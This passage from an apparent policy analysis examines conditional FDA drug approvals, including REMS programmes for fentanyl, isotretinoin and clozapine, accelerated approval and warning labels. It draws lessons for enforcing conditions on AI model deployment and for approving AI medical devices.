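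If a manufacturer violates its programme, the FDA can fine it up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million in total if the violations continue. The FDA can also declare the drug misbranded, which makes interstate sales illegal. For doctors and pharmacies, the penalty is suspension or removal by the programme's administrators. Because the manufacturer runs the programme, it has to enforce the rules on the doctors and pharmacies its sales depend on.

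| Condition | Who checked it | What happened if it was missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl: doctor, pharmacy and patient enrolled | The programme, before supply | No supply |
| Fentanyl: patient already used to opioids | The prescriber alone, until a redesign in 2019 | The manufacturers could warn or remove the prescriber |
| Isotretinoin: negative pregnancy test every month | The prescriber entered the result and the pharmacist asked the programme for authorisation | No supply |
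| Isotretinoin: two forms of contraception | The patient and prescriber each confirmed it | No supply without the confirmation, whether or not it was true |
| Clozapine: recent white blood cell count | The prescriber reported the result and the pharmacist checked it | No supply, until the programme ended in 2025 |

### Fentanyl: what doctors knew and what they prescribed

Fast-acting fentanyl products include lozenges, tablets and sprays that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. The FDA approved these products only for sudden flares of pain in cancer patients who already take other opioids around the clock. These patients must be "opioid-tolerant", meaning they have taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for at least a week. In anyone else, any dose could cause life-threatening breathing problems.

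The programme began in March 2012. Doctors and pharmacists had to complete training and enrol, and patients had to sign an agreement saying they understood the risks. Distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies.

Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the fentanyl programme through a freedom of information request. In the manufacturers' surveys after a year, 87.4% of prescribers knew that patients who were not opioid-tolerant must not receive the drugs. But when the manufacturers later analysed insurance claims at the FDA's request, they found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, were not opioid-tolerant. A year later the figure ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product.

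Neither measure is exact. Only a small minority of the prescribers the manufacturers contacted answered the surveys, and each received $125, so the respondents may have been unusually well informed. Claims data can miss opioids that patients obtained without insurance, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. The HHS Office of Inspector General also gives a lower figure, 42%, from the same year's assessment. But such errors are unlikely to fully account for a problem this large.

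Doctors were also prescribing the drugs for pain that the label did not cover. Four years into the programme, 34.2% of surveyed prescribers said they used them for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. Their most common reasons were that the drugs worked, that they acted quickly and that other medicines had failed. A year later, only 18.4% of prescribers believed that the label covered such pain. Many doctors therefore probably knew they were prescribing outside the label, which is generally legal, and more training would not have changed their minds. An FDA reviewer had written that it was unclear whether the answers reflected "a knowledge deficit or a disagreement".

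### What the FDA and the manufacturers did

The original patient agreement form for fentanyl required the doctor to declare "My patient is opioid tolerant". The manufacturers and some enrolled doctors complained that the form unduly restricted clinical judgement. The FDA replaced the declaration with one that said only that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance means. A doctor could now sign the form truthfully and prescribe fentanyl to a patient who had never taken an opioid.

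After that, the FDA mostly asked for more data. In August 2014 it told the manufacturers to track prescribing to patients who were not opioid-tolerant, and a year later it requested the claims analysis. It received the 51% figure in December 2015, asked for a more detailed analysis in November 2016, and concluded in December 2017 that the programme was not meeting its overall goal or most of its objectives.

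The manufacturers' plan for dealing with violations allowed them to warn, suspend or remove a doctor who prescribed fentanyl to a patient who was not opioid-tolerant. But they looked for violations mainly through programme records, helpline calls and reports from companies involved in the programme. They reported no such cases and removed no prescriber for inappropriate prescribing, although their own claims analysis had counted almost 13,000 such patients. The chance of detection, q in the rule for heeding a caveat, was close to zero, so the threat of removal gave doctors almost no reason to comply.

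By September 2019 the FDA had not found the manufacturers in violation of the programme. It told the inspector general that a programme can miss its goals through no fault of the manufacturer, and that the agency would then generally change the programme. A company can therefore meet all of a programme's requirements even when the programme is failing to protect patients.

The programme did have some effect. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, applied an interrupted time series analysis to Medicare prescriptions from 2010 to 2014. Prescribing dropped by 26.7% when the programme began, then rose by an average of 2% a month. At that rate, the fall would disappear in about 16 months:

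0.733 × 1.02¹⁶ ≈ 1.01

Prescribing returned to near its old level from the middle of 2013. The number of prescribers stayed lower, so each wrote more prescriptions on average. The recovery coincided with the rise of Subsys, a fentanyl spray whose manufacturer marketed it aggressively and helped doctors and patients with the programme's paperwork. In May 2019 a federal jury convicted company executives of bribing practitioners to prescribe Subsys outside its approved use.

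The initial drop was almost identical for patients with cancer (26.9%) and without it (27.0%). Enrolment and training made the drug harder to prescribe for everyone, so they discouraged its use in suitable patients as much as in unsuitable ones. The result was slightly better under a broader definition of cancer, with the share of prescriptions going to patients without cancer temporarily falling by 7.2%.

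Fleischman and colleagues also found a lasting improvement. Before the programme, about 30% of patients' first prescriptions went to people with no known opioid tolerance. That share fell by 22.5% in relative terms when the programme began, and continued to decline. These results are not directly comparable with the 51% in the manufacturers' report, because the two analyses covered different patients and defined tolerance differently. The manufacturers counted patients as tolerant only if they had filled a prescription for a sufficient dose covering the seven days immediately before the fentanyl. Fleischman and colleagues also accepted a sufficient average dose over any of several longer periods, up to 90 days. Someone who took 120 mg of morphine a day for 60 days and then nothing for 30 days would average 80 mg a day over the 90 days, and so would count as tolerant in their Medicare study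 but not in the manufacturers' analysis. Overall, the programme probably reduced dangerous prescribing, but a great deal of it continued.

In March 2019, five weeks after Rollman and colleagues published their study, the FDA announced a stricter design for the TIRF REMS programme, which covers fentanyl. Doctors would have to document a patient's opioid tolerance with every prescription for use outside hospital, and patients would join a registry, as Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*. FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb acknowledged that there might be "a disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescriber behavior".

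### Isotretinoin: a test before every prescription

Isotretinoin clears severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. Its manufacturers once ran separate safety programmes, including SMART. In 2004, FDA advisers recommended a single programme with a tighter link between pregnancy tests and dispensing, according to an FDA presentation. That programme, iPLEDGE, took effect in 2006.

A woman who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before starting isotretinoin and another every month, because each prescription lasted about a month. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* describes the monthly sequence. The doctor confirms the negative test, the counselling and the use of two contraceptives, and the patient separately confirms her contraception. Both must confirm within seven days of the test, and the pharmacist then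 needs authorisation from the iPLEDGE programme before dispensing the drug.

The tests addressed a weakness in SMART. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* reports that more than a third of women under SMART did not receive the required tests, and that about 13% of the pregnancies exposed to the drug had begun before treatment. But perfect testing before treatment could have prevented exposure in only that 13%. The other 87% began during treatment, after women used contraception inconsistently, chose an ineffective method or tried unsuccessfully to abstain. A monthly test can detect such a pregnancy so that the woman stops taking the drug, but the fetus may already have been exposed.

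The manufacturers' own figures suggest a similar limit. IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), from the manufacturers' group, reports that the programme detected at least 516 pregnancies before exposure in its first 16 years, or about 32 a year. Meanwhile, the FDA's database of side effects received between 218 and 310 reports of pregnancies among isotretinoin users each year after 2011, according to the Harvard Gazette. If both counts were complete, the tests would have caught between 9% and 13% of the pregnancies:

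32 ÷ (32 + 310) = 9%  
32 ÷ (32 + 218) = 13%

The counts come from different sources and probably miss some cases, so this is only a rough guide.

It is harder to tell whether iPLEDGE reduced pregnancies overall. Reported pregnancies peaked at 768 in 2006, the year it began, and then fell. The peak may partly reflect better detection, since the programme tested and registered every patient. The later fall could also reflect fewer women taking the drug or less complete reporting. John Barbieri, who co-wrote the study behind these figures, told Medical Xpress (2019) that iPLEDGE "may not be deterring pregnancies".

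Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, compared iPLEDGE with SMART in one large health system and found no evidence of a significant reduction. However, they had only 29 exposed pregnancies to analyse. Had these been split almost evenly between two periods of equal use, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would have run from about half to about double:

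e^(±1.96 × √(1/15 + 1/14)) ≈ 0.5 to 2.1

A study of this size could easily miss a substantial benefit.

Canada's voluntary programme calls for two negative pregnancy tests before treatment and two forms of contraception. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* reports between 3.1 and 6.2 pregnancies during treatment per 1,000 users, among 59,271 female patients in four provinces. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* gives annual rates of 3 to 5 per 1,000 for the American programme, iPLEDGE, after its first year. The Canadian figures come from health records, while the American ones depend on reports, which are more likely to miss pregnancies. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the much stricter American system has produced a much lower rate.

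The rules also delay treatment for women who are not pregnant. A patient who did not collect her first prescription within the seven-day window had to wait 19 days before taking another pregnancy test. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that this lockout identified at least 12 pregnancies between March 2017 and September 2022, or about two a year. In March 2023 most members of two FDA advisory committees voted to change the lockout, but they could not agree on a replacement and repeatedly cited a lack of data. The FDA later agreed to five changes that eased the programme, including its testing procedures, according to Citeline's *Isotretinoin REMS Modifications Show How Advisory Panel Can Push FDA*.

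Another dispute was over home pregnancy tests, which the FDA had allowed during the COVID-19 pandemic. FDA reviewers wanted to stop allowing them, partly because some patients had falsified results. Home testing means the programme again relies on what the patient reports, whereas she cannot easily alter a result from a certified laboratory.

### Clozapine: the cost to patients who need the drug

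According to The Medical Letter's *REMS Removal for Clozapine* (2025), clozapine is generally considered the most effective drug for schizophrenia. It can help patients when other drugs have failed, and it reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics do. But it can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, which can be fatal.

The programme therefore required blood tests every week at first, then every two weeks, and finally every month. The results went into a database that pharmacists could consult (Brown, 2025, *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia*). A blood count is direct evidence of the danger the rule was meant to prevent, unlike a signature on the fentanyl form.

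The burden fell on people with severe mental illness, whose treatment could be interrupted by a missed appointment or a delayed lab report. Patients and caregivers told an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024 that the programme sometimes impeded access. The FDA (2025) accepted this concern and expected access to improve without the programme, but did not estimate in its announcement how many people had gone without the drug. The testimony therefore makes it plausible that the rule deterred use, but does not measure the effect.

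The FDA ended the clozapine programme on June 13, 2025. After reviewing 20 years of data from different health systems, it concluded that the danger remained, but that doctors understood both the danger and the need for tests much better than when it approved the drug in 1989. Its advisers generally agreed that blood tests should continue, but saw no further need for doctors to report them. The boxed warning and the recommended testing schedule remain. Kuntz (2025) notes in *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS* that prescribers are now solely responsible for deciding whether clozapine is appropriate.

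A condition can stop being useful even if the drug remains just as dangerous, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 10,000 patients would benefit from a drug. Taking it without blood tests raises a patient's risk of death by 0.2 percentage points, while not taking the drug raises it by 0.5 points. A mandatory programme ensures that every user is tested, but deters 5% of patients from taking the drug.

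| Patients who would be tested without the programme | Deaths without the programme | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 × 0.2% = 10 | 500 × 0.5% = 2.5 |
| 90% | 1,000 × 0.2% = 2 | 500 × 0.5% = 2.5 |

The programme saves lives when doctors are careless about testing, but it causes more deaths than it prevents once most of them test anyway, because it still deters the same number of patients. A regulator therefore needs to know how people would behave without a condition before deciding whether to keep it.

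The FDA is betting that testing will continue without enforcement. Antidepressants are a discouraging precedent, since doctors did not noticeably increase monitoring when the FDA advised it. Clozapine prescribers are more likely to keep monitoring patients, because decades of mandatory tests have made it routine. Researchers can now check whether testing declines and whether more patients start the drug. They will have to account for a gradual change, because pharmacists were allowed to stop checking blood counts in February 2025, months before the programme formally ended.

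### Can anyone show that REMS work?

The inspector general's 2013 review examined the FDA's most recent assessments of 49 programmes. The FDA had concluded that only seven were meeting all their goals.

| Main component | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | FDA did not decide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication guide | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Communication plan | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
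| Safe-use elements | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |

The strictest programmes have the worst record in this table, but they are not necessarily less effective than leaflets. They cover the most dangerous drugs and may have more ambitious goals. A leaflet may only have to inform patients, while a programme that aims to prevent all fetal exposure, for example, counts as failing after a single exposed pregnancy, even if it has prevented hundreds.

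The data were also poor. Manufacturers left requested information out of 23 of the 49 assessments, and the FDA had no authority to punish them for most of these gaps. All 49 assessment plans called for surveys of what patients or health professionals knew, but the fentanyl programme shows that such knowledge can be a poor guide to what people do. The law required the FDA to evaluate the safe-use elements of at least one drug each year. By the end of 2011 it had done so only once, for isotretinoin, and without data on use before the programme. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the FDA had no reliable way to evaluate whether REMS worked.

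The 2020 review found similar problems with opioids. Besides the fentanyl programme, it covered one for long-acting opioids, which relied on voluntary training for prescribers. In the training's first four years, 88,316 prescribers completed it, 46% of the target. Harm from the drugs fell, but it had been falling before the programme began, so the FDA could not tell whether the programme had helped. In 2018 the agency changed the programme's goal from reducing harm to educating prescribers, which is easier to measure but may not reduce harm.

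The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended making the training compulsory. The FDA refused, because enforcing it would require a restrictive system like the one for fentanyl but much larger, which could keep patients from drugs they needed. It was more receptive to seeking simpler powers to fine manufacturers. Existing penalties were impractical for minor violations, and declaring a drug misbranded could cut off patients who were using it properly.

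### Attested and enforced conditions

An attested condition requires someone to state that a fact is true, while an enforced condition requires the supplier to withhold the product until there is evidence of the fact. Many programmes combine the two. The fentanyl programme enforced enrolment, but doctors only had to attest to what they knew about opioid tolerance. In iPLEDGE, the isotretinoin programme, the pharmacy could not dispense the drug without a recorded negative pregnancy test, but nobody could verify that a couple used contraception.

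When a supplier must see evidence before a sale, missing evidence is enough to stop the sale, so no one has to detect and punish a violation afterwards. But the evidence must concern the danger itself. A training certificate is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that a particular patient can safely take fentanyl. The person providing the evidence should also have no strong reason to falsify it, which is why a laboratory report is better evidence than a photograph of a home test.

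An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can control who uses it, much as a pharmacy controls who receives a restricted drug. Anthropic did this when it restricted Mythos 5 to government-approved organisations. The developer can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a pharmacy has to wait until the patient returns for the next prescription.

However, the developer cannot see what happens to an answer after it leaves the server. Suppose a model's approval requires a qualified person to review every answer before a bank acts on it. If the bank only ticks a box to confirm this, the condition is attested but not enforced. To enforce it, the developer could demand review records or an outside auditor's certificate and suspend the account if the bank did not provide them. The bank might still falsify the records, and careful customers would have the extra work of producing them,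 just as suitable cancer patients had to go through the fentanyl programme's paperwork.

The ability to cut off customers also does little if the developer does not use it. The fentanyl manufacturers could remove doctors who broke the rules, and had claims data showing widespread violations, but they removed nobody. An AI developer that earns money from each request has a similar reason not to look closely at how its customers use the model. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by giving an independent body access to the usage data, or by making suspension automatic when evidence of compliance is missing.

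None of this works for an open-weight model once a company has downloaded it. The developer may have asked the company to attest before the download that it accepts certain conditions, but there is no monthly renewal at which to check the attestation. If the developer later discovers a danger and removes the model from its website, existing copies will keep working, and their owners can pass them on. A cloud provider that hosts the model can still refuse service, but a company with its own hardware does not need one. To enforce a condition on such a company, a regulator would have to inspect it or require separate approval for the particular use, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes for high-risk fields.

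## Accelerated approval and labels that admit uncertainty

A woman had to show a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacy could give her isotretinoin. Under accelerated approval, the manufacturer confirms a drug's benefit after patients have started taking it, sometimes many years after. The label states that the benefit is unconfirmed, but doctors may prescribe the drug like any other.

### How accelerated approval works

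The FDA normally approves a drug on evidence that it helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. For serious diseases with few treatments, the agency can instead rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a full one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

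The pathway began as a response to the HIV epidemic, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a report for an institute that assesses the value of drugs. It has brought patients some very effective medicines early. Merck credits it with making the cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. Other drugs will inevitably prove less effective than hoped, and the confirmatory trial is supposed to identify them.

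Confirmatory trials are one kind of postmarketing requirement, a study that the FDA orders a manufacturer to carry out after approval. Other required studies examine suspected safety problems or a drug's effects in children. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, an FDA report to Congress, defines a postmarketing commitment as a study that the manufacturer has agreed to in writing but is not required to conduct.

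### Do manufacturers finish their studies?

Most accelerated approvals eventually become full ones. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval*, a review by an advocacy group, covers 344 approvals, counting each use of a drug separately. Of these, 189 (55%) had become full approvals, 45 (13%) had ended in withdrawal and 110 (32%) were still open. *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* gives similar shares for 1992 to 2025 and reports that the average time to full approval fell from 57 months in 1992–2014 to 38 months in 2015–2025. If those periods refer to the year of the accelerated approval, part of the fall comes from how the average is calculated, because a drug given accelerated approval in 2023 could be included only if it received full approval quickly.

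Many trials still run late. Dardouri and DiStefano report in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* that 24 confirmatory requirements were past their original deadlines in January 2026. The median delay was less than five months, but seven were more than a year late and one was almost five years late. The lung cancer drug adagrasib had the most potential patients, more than 33,000. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found 35 of 104 drugs behind schedule (34%). Measured against the 110 open approvals, the 24 late requirements would be about 22%. This suggests some progress, although the two counts used different methods.

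Meeting a deadline can also mean little if the deadline is many years away. The FDA approved Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, in 2009, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that its new confirmatory trial will not finish until 2030.

Figures for postmarketing duties of all kinds depend heavily on which ones are counted. Of the 316 requirements the FDA set in fiscal 2018, manufacturers had completed 35% and were behind on 24% by fiscal 2024, according to *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. RAPS's *Study* describes a much better record among drugs the FDA approved from 2016, with 76 of 88 trials complete by the end of 2023. But those 88 trials are a small part of the total and may have been easier to finish than the rest.

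The FDA's best figure is that, by late 2024, it had closed 98% of the 1,636 duties that were open when Congress changed the law in September 2007. In the agency's drug centre, however, the FDA closed 406 of the 1,525 closed duties (27%) by releasing the company from them. Another 14 were still delayed after more than 17 years.

Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases, illustrates the danger of waiting until after approval to collect safety data. FDA experts argued against approving it, partly because the safety data were limited, but the agency approved it in 2021 and required a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the manufacturer had enrolled 21 patients four years later. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug. Liver damage was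 one of the side effects the study was meant to investigate.

Manufacturers have a financial reason to delay confirmatory trials. If a drug earns $200 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing its trial, each year of delay preserves $80 million in expected sales that a failure would have ended. A company confident in its drug has less to gain from delay, since a good result secures the approval and may persuade more insurers to pay.

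### The powers Congress added in 2022

In late 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The act lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gives it a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Manufacturers must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.

The rule on starting early addresses a problem that approval creates. Fewer patients volunteer for a trial once they can get the drug from their own doctor. Folotyn's trials had not started when the FDA approved it, and enrolling patients became harder as the drug became part of ordinary care. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that companies finished faster when they had begun the trial before approval. Companies also finished faster when the drug had larger benefits,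 so some of the difference may be due to better drugs rather than earlier starts.

Withdrawals have become more common. The FDA ended six accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has ended 25 since, usually with the manufacturer's cooperation. It began this effort before the new law. Manufacturers have contested only three proposed withdrawals of accelerated approvals. The disputes lasted 11 months for the cancer drug Avastin, 30 for Makena, and seven for Pepaxto, the only one of the three to go through the new procedure.

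The FDA still decides when to use these powers, which a researcher quoted in KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023) called "discretionary rather than mandatory". In September 2025 the agency granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living American patients, and let the company wait until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients in its trial. Sarepta has continued to sell Exondys 51, a muscular dystrophy drug from 2016, after missing the deadline for confirming its benefit.

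The 2022 law also created a council within the FDA to oversee the pathway. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a review by the HHS inspector general, found problems with 3 of 24 drugs, two of which are now off the market. The review recommended that the FDA define when the council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026 without any action on it.

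### Prescribing before the results arrive

Doctors can prescribe an unconfirmed drug for several years even when its manufacturer meets its deadlines. By August 2025 the FDA had withdrawn 23 cancer uses that it had approved on single-arm trials, which have no comparison group. These uses had been on the market for an average of five years, and one for ten, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*.

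Doctors do not seem to have avoided the drugs that later failed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of Medicare patients who took a cancer drug with accelerated approval took one that was later withdrawn from the market. If doctors had recognised the weak drugs, this share should have been well below the 13% or 14% of accelerated approvals that end in withdrawal. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different drugs and periods. Many doctors don't know which kind of approval a drug has, or don't tell their patients.

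Insurers have more reason to look at how a drug was approved, because they pay for it. Independence Blue Cross announced that it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval for their first 18 months, but this is unusual. Three studies found that insurers' restrictions depend mostly on price and to some extent on cost-effectiveness, not on whether the FDA used a faster review. A former drug company executive also described insurers that restricted a fully approved drug because they assumed it had only accelerated approval. State laws and successful appeals by patients have led several insurers to relax their controls on cancer drugs.

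A drug can stay on sale after the FDA withdraws one of its approvals. On September 30, 2026, the FDA ended Zepzelca's accelerated approval for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. A larger trial had failed to show that the drug extended survival. But Zepzelca remains on sale as a maintenance treatment in combination with another drug, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). Doctors can therefore still prescribe it off-label for the withdrawn use, and insurers will have to decide whether to pay.

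### Makena: years on the market after a failed trial

The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. Its label said that no controlled trial had demonstrated a direct benefit, such as fewer deaths or illnesses among newborns. In the confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, the drug neither reduced early births nor improved babies' health. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer objected, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

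Doctors could therefore keep prescribing the drug for about four years after it failed the trial its approval depended on. Brand sales don't reliably show how many doctors stopped voluntarily, because generic versions arrived in 2018 and took part of the market. The label and the trial results left the choice to doctors until the FDA's final decision removed it for all of them at once.

### Aduhelm: an approved drug that few patients received

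Aduhelm clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The FDA's advisers voted against a full approval because the evidence that it helped patients was inadequate. In June 2021 the agency instead granted accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, plaque removal, and three advisers resigned. Biogen initially priced the drug at $56,000 a year. The label carried a standard statement that continued approval might depend on a trial confirming the benefit.

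Biogen reported only about $3 million in Aduhelm revenue for 2021. At the initial price, that would pay for roughly 54 patient-years of treatment:

$3 million ÷ $56,000 ≈ 54

In April 2022 Medicare, which insures most Americans with Alzheimer's disease, decided to pay for Aduhelm only for patients in approved clinical trials. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, Medicare had not previously put such conditions on coverage of an FDA-approved drug. Medicare was also demanding clinical data that the FDA had not required. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

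The label can't explain why Aduhelm failed to sell. Cancer drugs with accelerated approval carry similar statements, yet Medicare spent $9.1 billion in 2019 on those whose benefit was still unconfirmed. Medicare's final decision on Aduhelm is a better explanation, but sales were already poor in 2021, before that decision. Doctors, hospitals and private insurers were holding back because of the high price, the safety concerns and the public dispute between the FDA and its advisers. Many were probably also waiting for Medicare, which had opened its review in July 2021. Its final decision removed most of the remaining market.

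### The black triangle

British regulators have for decades put a black triangle on the labels of new drugs, and the European Union adopted the symbol in 2013. It shows doctors and patients that a drug is under additional monitoring. Its official purpose is to encourage reports of side effects, but it could also make doctors more careful about which patients they give the drug to.

*Impact of the black triangle label on prescribing of new drugs* (Horton, Gerhard and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the triangle made doctors cautious, using records from more than 600 British general practices. If it did, the researchers reasoned, new prescriptions should rise once regulators removed it. They examined escitalopram, an antidepressant, and tadalafil and vardenafil, two drugs for erectile dysfunction.

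| New prescriptions per million patients per month (median) | With the triangle | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | 312 | 126 |
| Tadalafil and vardenafil | 460 | 377 |

Prescribing fell, contrary to expectations. Competition had a much clearer effect. After a cheap generic version of the antidepressant sertraline became available, doctors started more and more patients on it, while escitalopram's share fell. Tadalafil and vardenafil also lost share when a generic version of sildenafil (Viagra) arrived.

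Patients who started these drugs under the triangle were less likely to have several other illnesses or a recent hospital stay. Horton and colleagues found similar differences among patients starting comparable drugs without a triangle, so doctors' habits had probably changed for reasons other than the triangle.

The study covers only three drugs, and because it measures what happened when the triangle disappeared, it can't show whether doctors would have prescribed even more at launch without it. Companies also tend to promote a drug hardest when it is new, which could hide some caution among doctors. Even so, the result counts against the symbol. In surveys from the 1990s, only half to two-thirds of doctors knew what it meant, and at one time about a quarter of the drugs that should have carried it did not. The FDA declined a recommendation to adopt a similar mark, partly because it feared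 that doctors and patients would misinterpret it.

### What an explanation can add

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two American doctors who studied risk communication, tested words instead of a symbol in a randomised trial of 2,944 American adults, published in 2011. *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reports that 39% of participants mistakenly thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs.

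Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) reports the results of an experiment in which participants made two choices between drugs. The first was between a drug that lowered cholesterol and one that reduced heart attacks, and the second was between a new heartburn drug and one that had been on the market for eight years. One group got no explanation. Another read a brief one, for example that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs, and a third also got direct advice on which drug to ask for.

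| Share of participants who | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Would request the drug that reduced heart attacks if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |

The explanation raised the share of people choosing the better-tested drug by 12 and 19 percentage points, and adding advice did not raise it further. Chance is an unlikely cause, given random assignment and almost 1,000 people in each group.

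Several differences could explain why these sentences worked and the triangle did not. Readers can understand the sentences without first learning what a symbol means. The sentences also corrected a mistaken belief, whereas the triangle marks a drug as new, which doctors usually know already. Participants were also shown a better-tested alternative. And because the triangle appears on every new drug, it doesn't help doctors tell a doubtful one from the rest. Schwartz and Woloshin's slides, *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, separate the standard uncertainty of all new drugs from the extra uncertainty of a drug with only preliminary evidence of benefit. Drugs with accelerated approval belong in the second group.

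The two studies also measured different things. Horton and colleagues counted prescriptions, while the participants in the 2011 trial made hypothetical choices that cost them nothing. They read the explanation moments before answering, and no doctor, insurer or advertisement intervened. Suppose that in practice a quarter of patients read such a statement and half of those have a real say in the prescription. An effect of 12 points would then shrink to 1.5:

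12 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.5

These shares are invented, but they show how a large effect in a survey could barely show up in prescribing data. The fentanyl programme is another reason for doubt, because most of the doctors surveyed knew the rule on opioid tolerance, yet many patients were given the drug against that rule.

A newer survey has similar limits. For *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, Cherla asked 1,105 American adults in May 2025 whether they would take a hypothetical lung cancer drug, then gave them one sentence about a gap in the evidence and asked again. The share likely to take it fell from 67% to 57%. The largest fall, from 68% to 53%, was among people told that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours. But every participant received a statement, so part of the change may come from being asked twice and guessing what the researcher expected. The share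 who felt certain that the drug would work well fell only from 37% to 35%, which is odd if the sentence changed their minds about the evidence.

Lower use is not always the right goal, either. According to NBCC's *In JAMA* (2026), a summary from a breast cancer patients' group, many patients would accept more uncertainty in return for speed if they had no other treatment. A good explanation might leave such a patient's decision unchanged.

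The FDA now requires labels for drugs with accelerated approval to describe the uncertainty about their benefits, but labels often omit it. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *New cancer drug approvals*, found that the agency had passed on to clinicians less than half of the important uncertainties about cancer drugs it approved from 2019 to 2022. The FDA's own reviewers had already written these uncertainties down, one of the researchers told AJMC (2025), so better labels would not require new research. The benefits of drugs with regular approval can also be uncertain. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, and these also relied on surrogate endpoints, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

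### Building on an AI model before the tests are finished

A government could likewise approve an AI model on condition that the developer tests it further. Until the results arrive, deployers could connect the model to their software, train staff to use it and retire the systems it replaced. Each step would make it more expensive to stop using the model.

Suppose a company would avoid $60,000 in losses by dropping a model with a serious flaw. Dropping it costs $20,000 at first and $5,000 more for each month the company has used it, so after eight months the cost equals the benefit. If a study revealed the flaw only after a year, the company would keep the model, although it would have dropped it if it had known at the start.

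Users may also resist when a regulator tries to withdraw a product. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded a halt to shipments of Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. Patients and their parents campaigned to restore access, and the agency allowed treatment to resume for patients who could still walk. Companies that had rebuilt their services around an AI model would have commercial reasons to campaign against its withdrawal.

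A regulator could limit this dependence by requiring the developer to begin the study before approval and by restricting the number of deployers until the study ends. It could also make the approval expire on a fixed date unless the developer has submitted the results. An accelerated drug approval continues until the FDA or the manufacturer acts, so the company benefits from delay. With automatic expiry, a developer that delayed would lose its sales, and deployers would know from the start that they might have to switch. But the study would have to be much faster than a drug trial, because a developer may replace its model within months.

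## AI in medicine: conditions on tools already in use

Doctors and hospitals already use AI products that regulators have approved with conditions. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, according to TechTarget. In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments, with human review that loosens in stages.

### How the FDA authorises an AI device

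A manufacturer's application includes an intended-use statement, which specifies what the device does, who should operate it and on which patients. The FDA judges the evidence against this statement, and the labelling must match it. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device the FDA has already cleared. This route does not normally require clinical data (Healthcare Brew, 2025).

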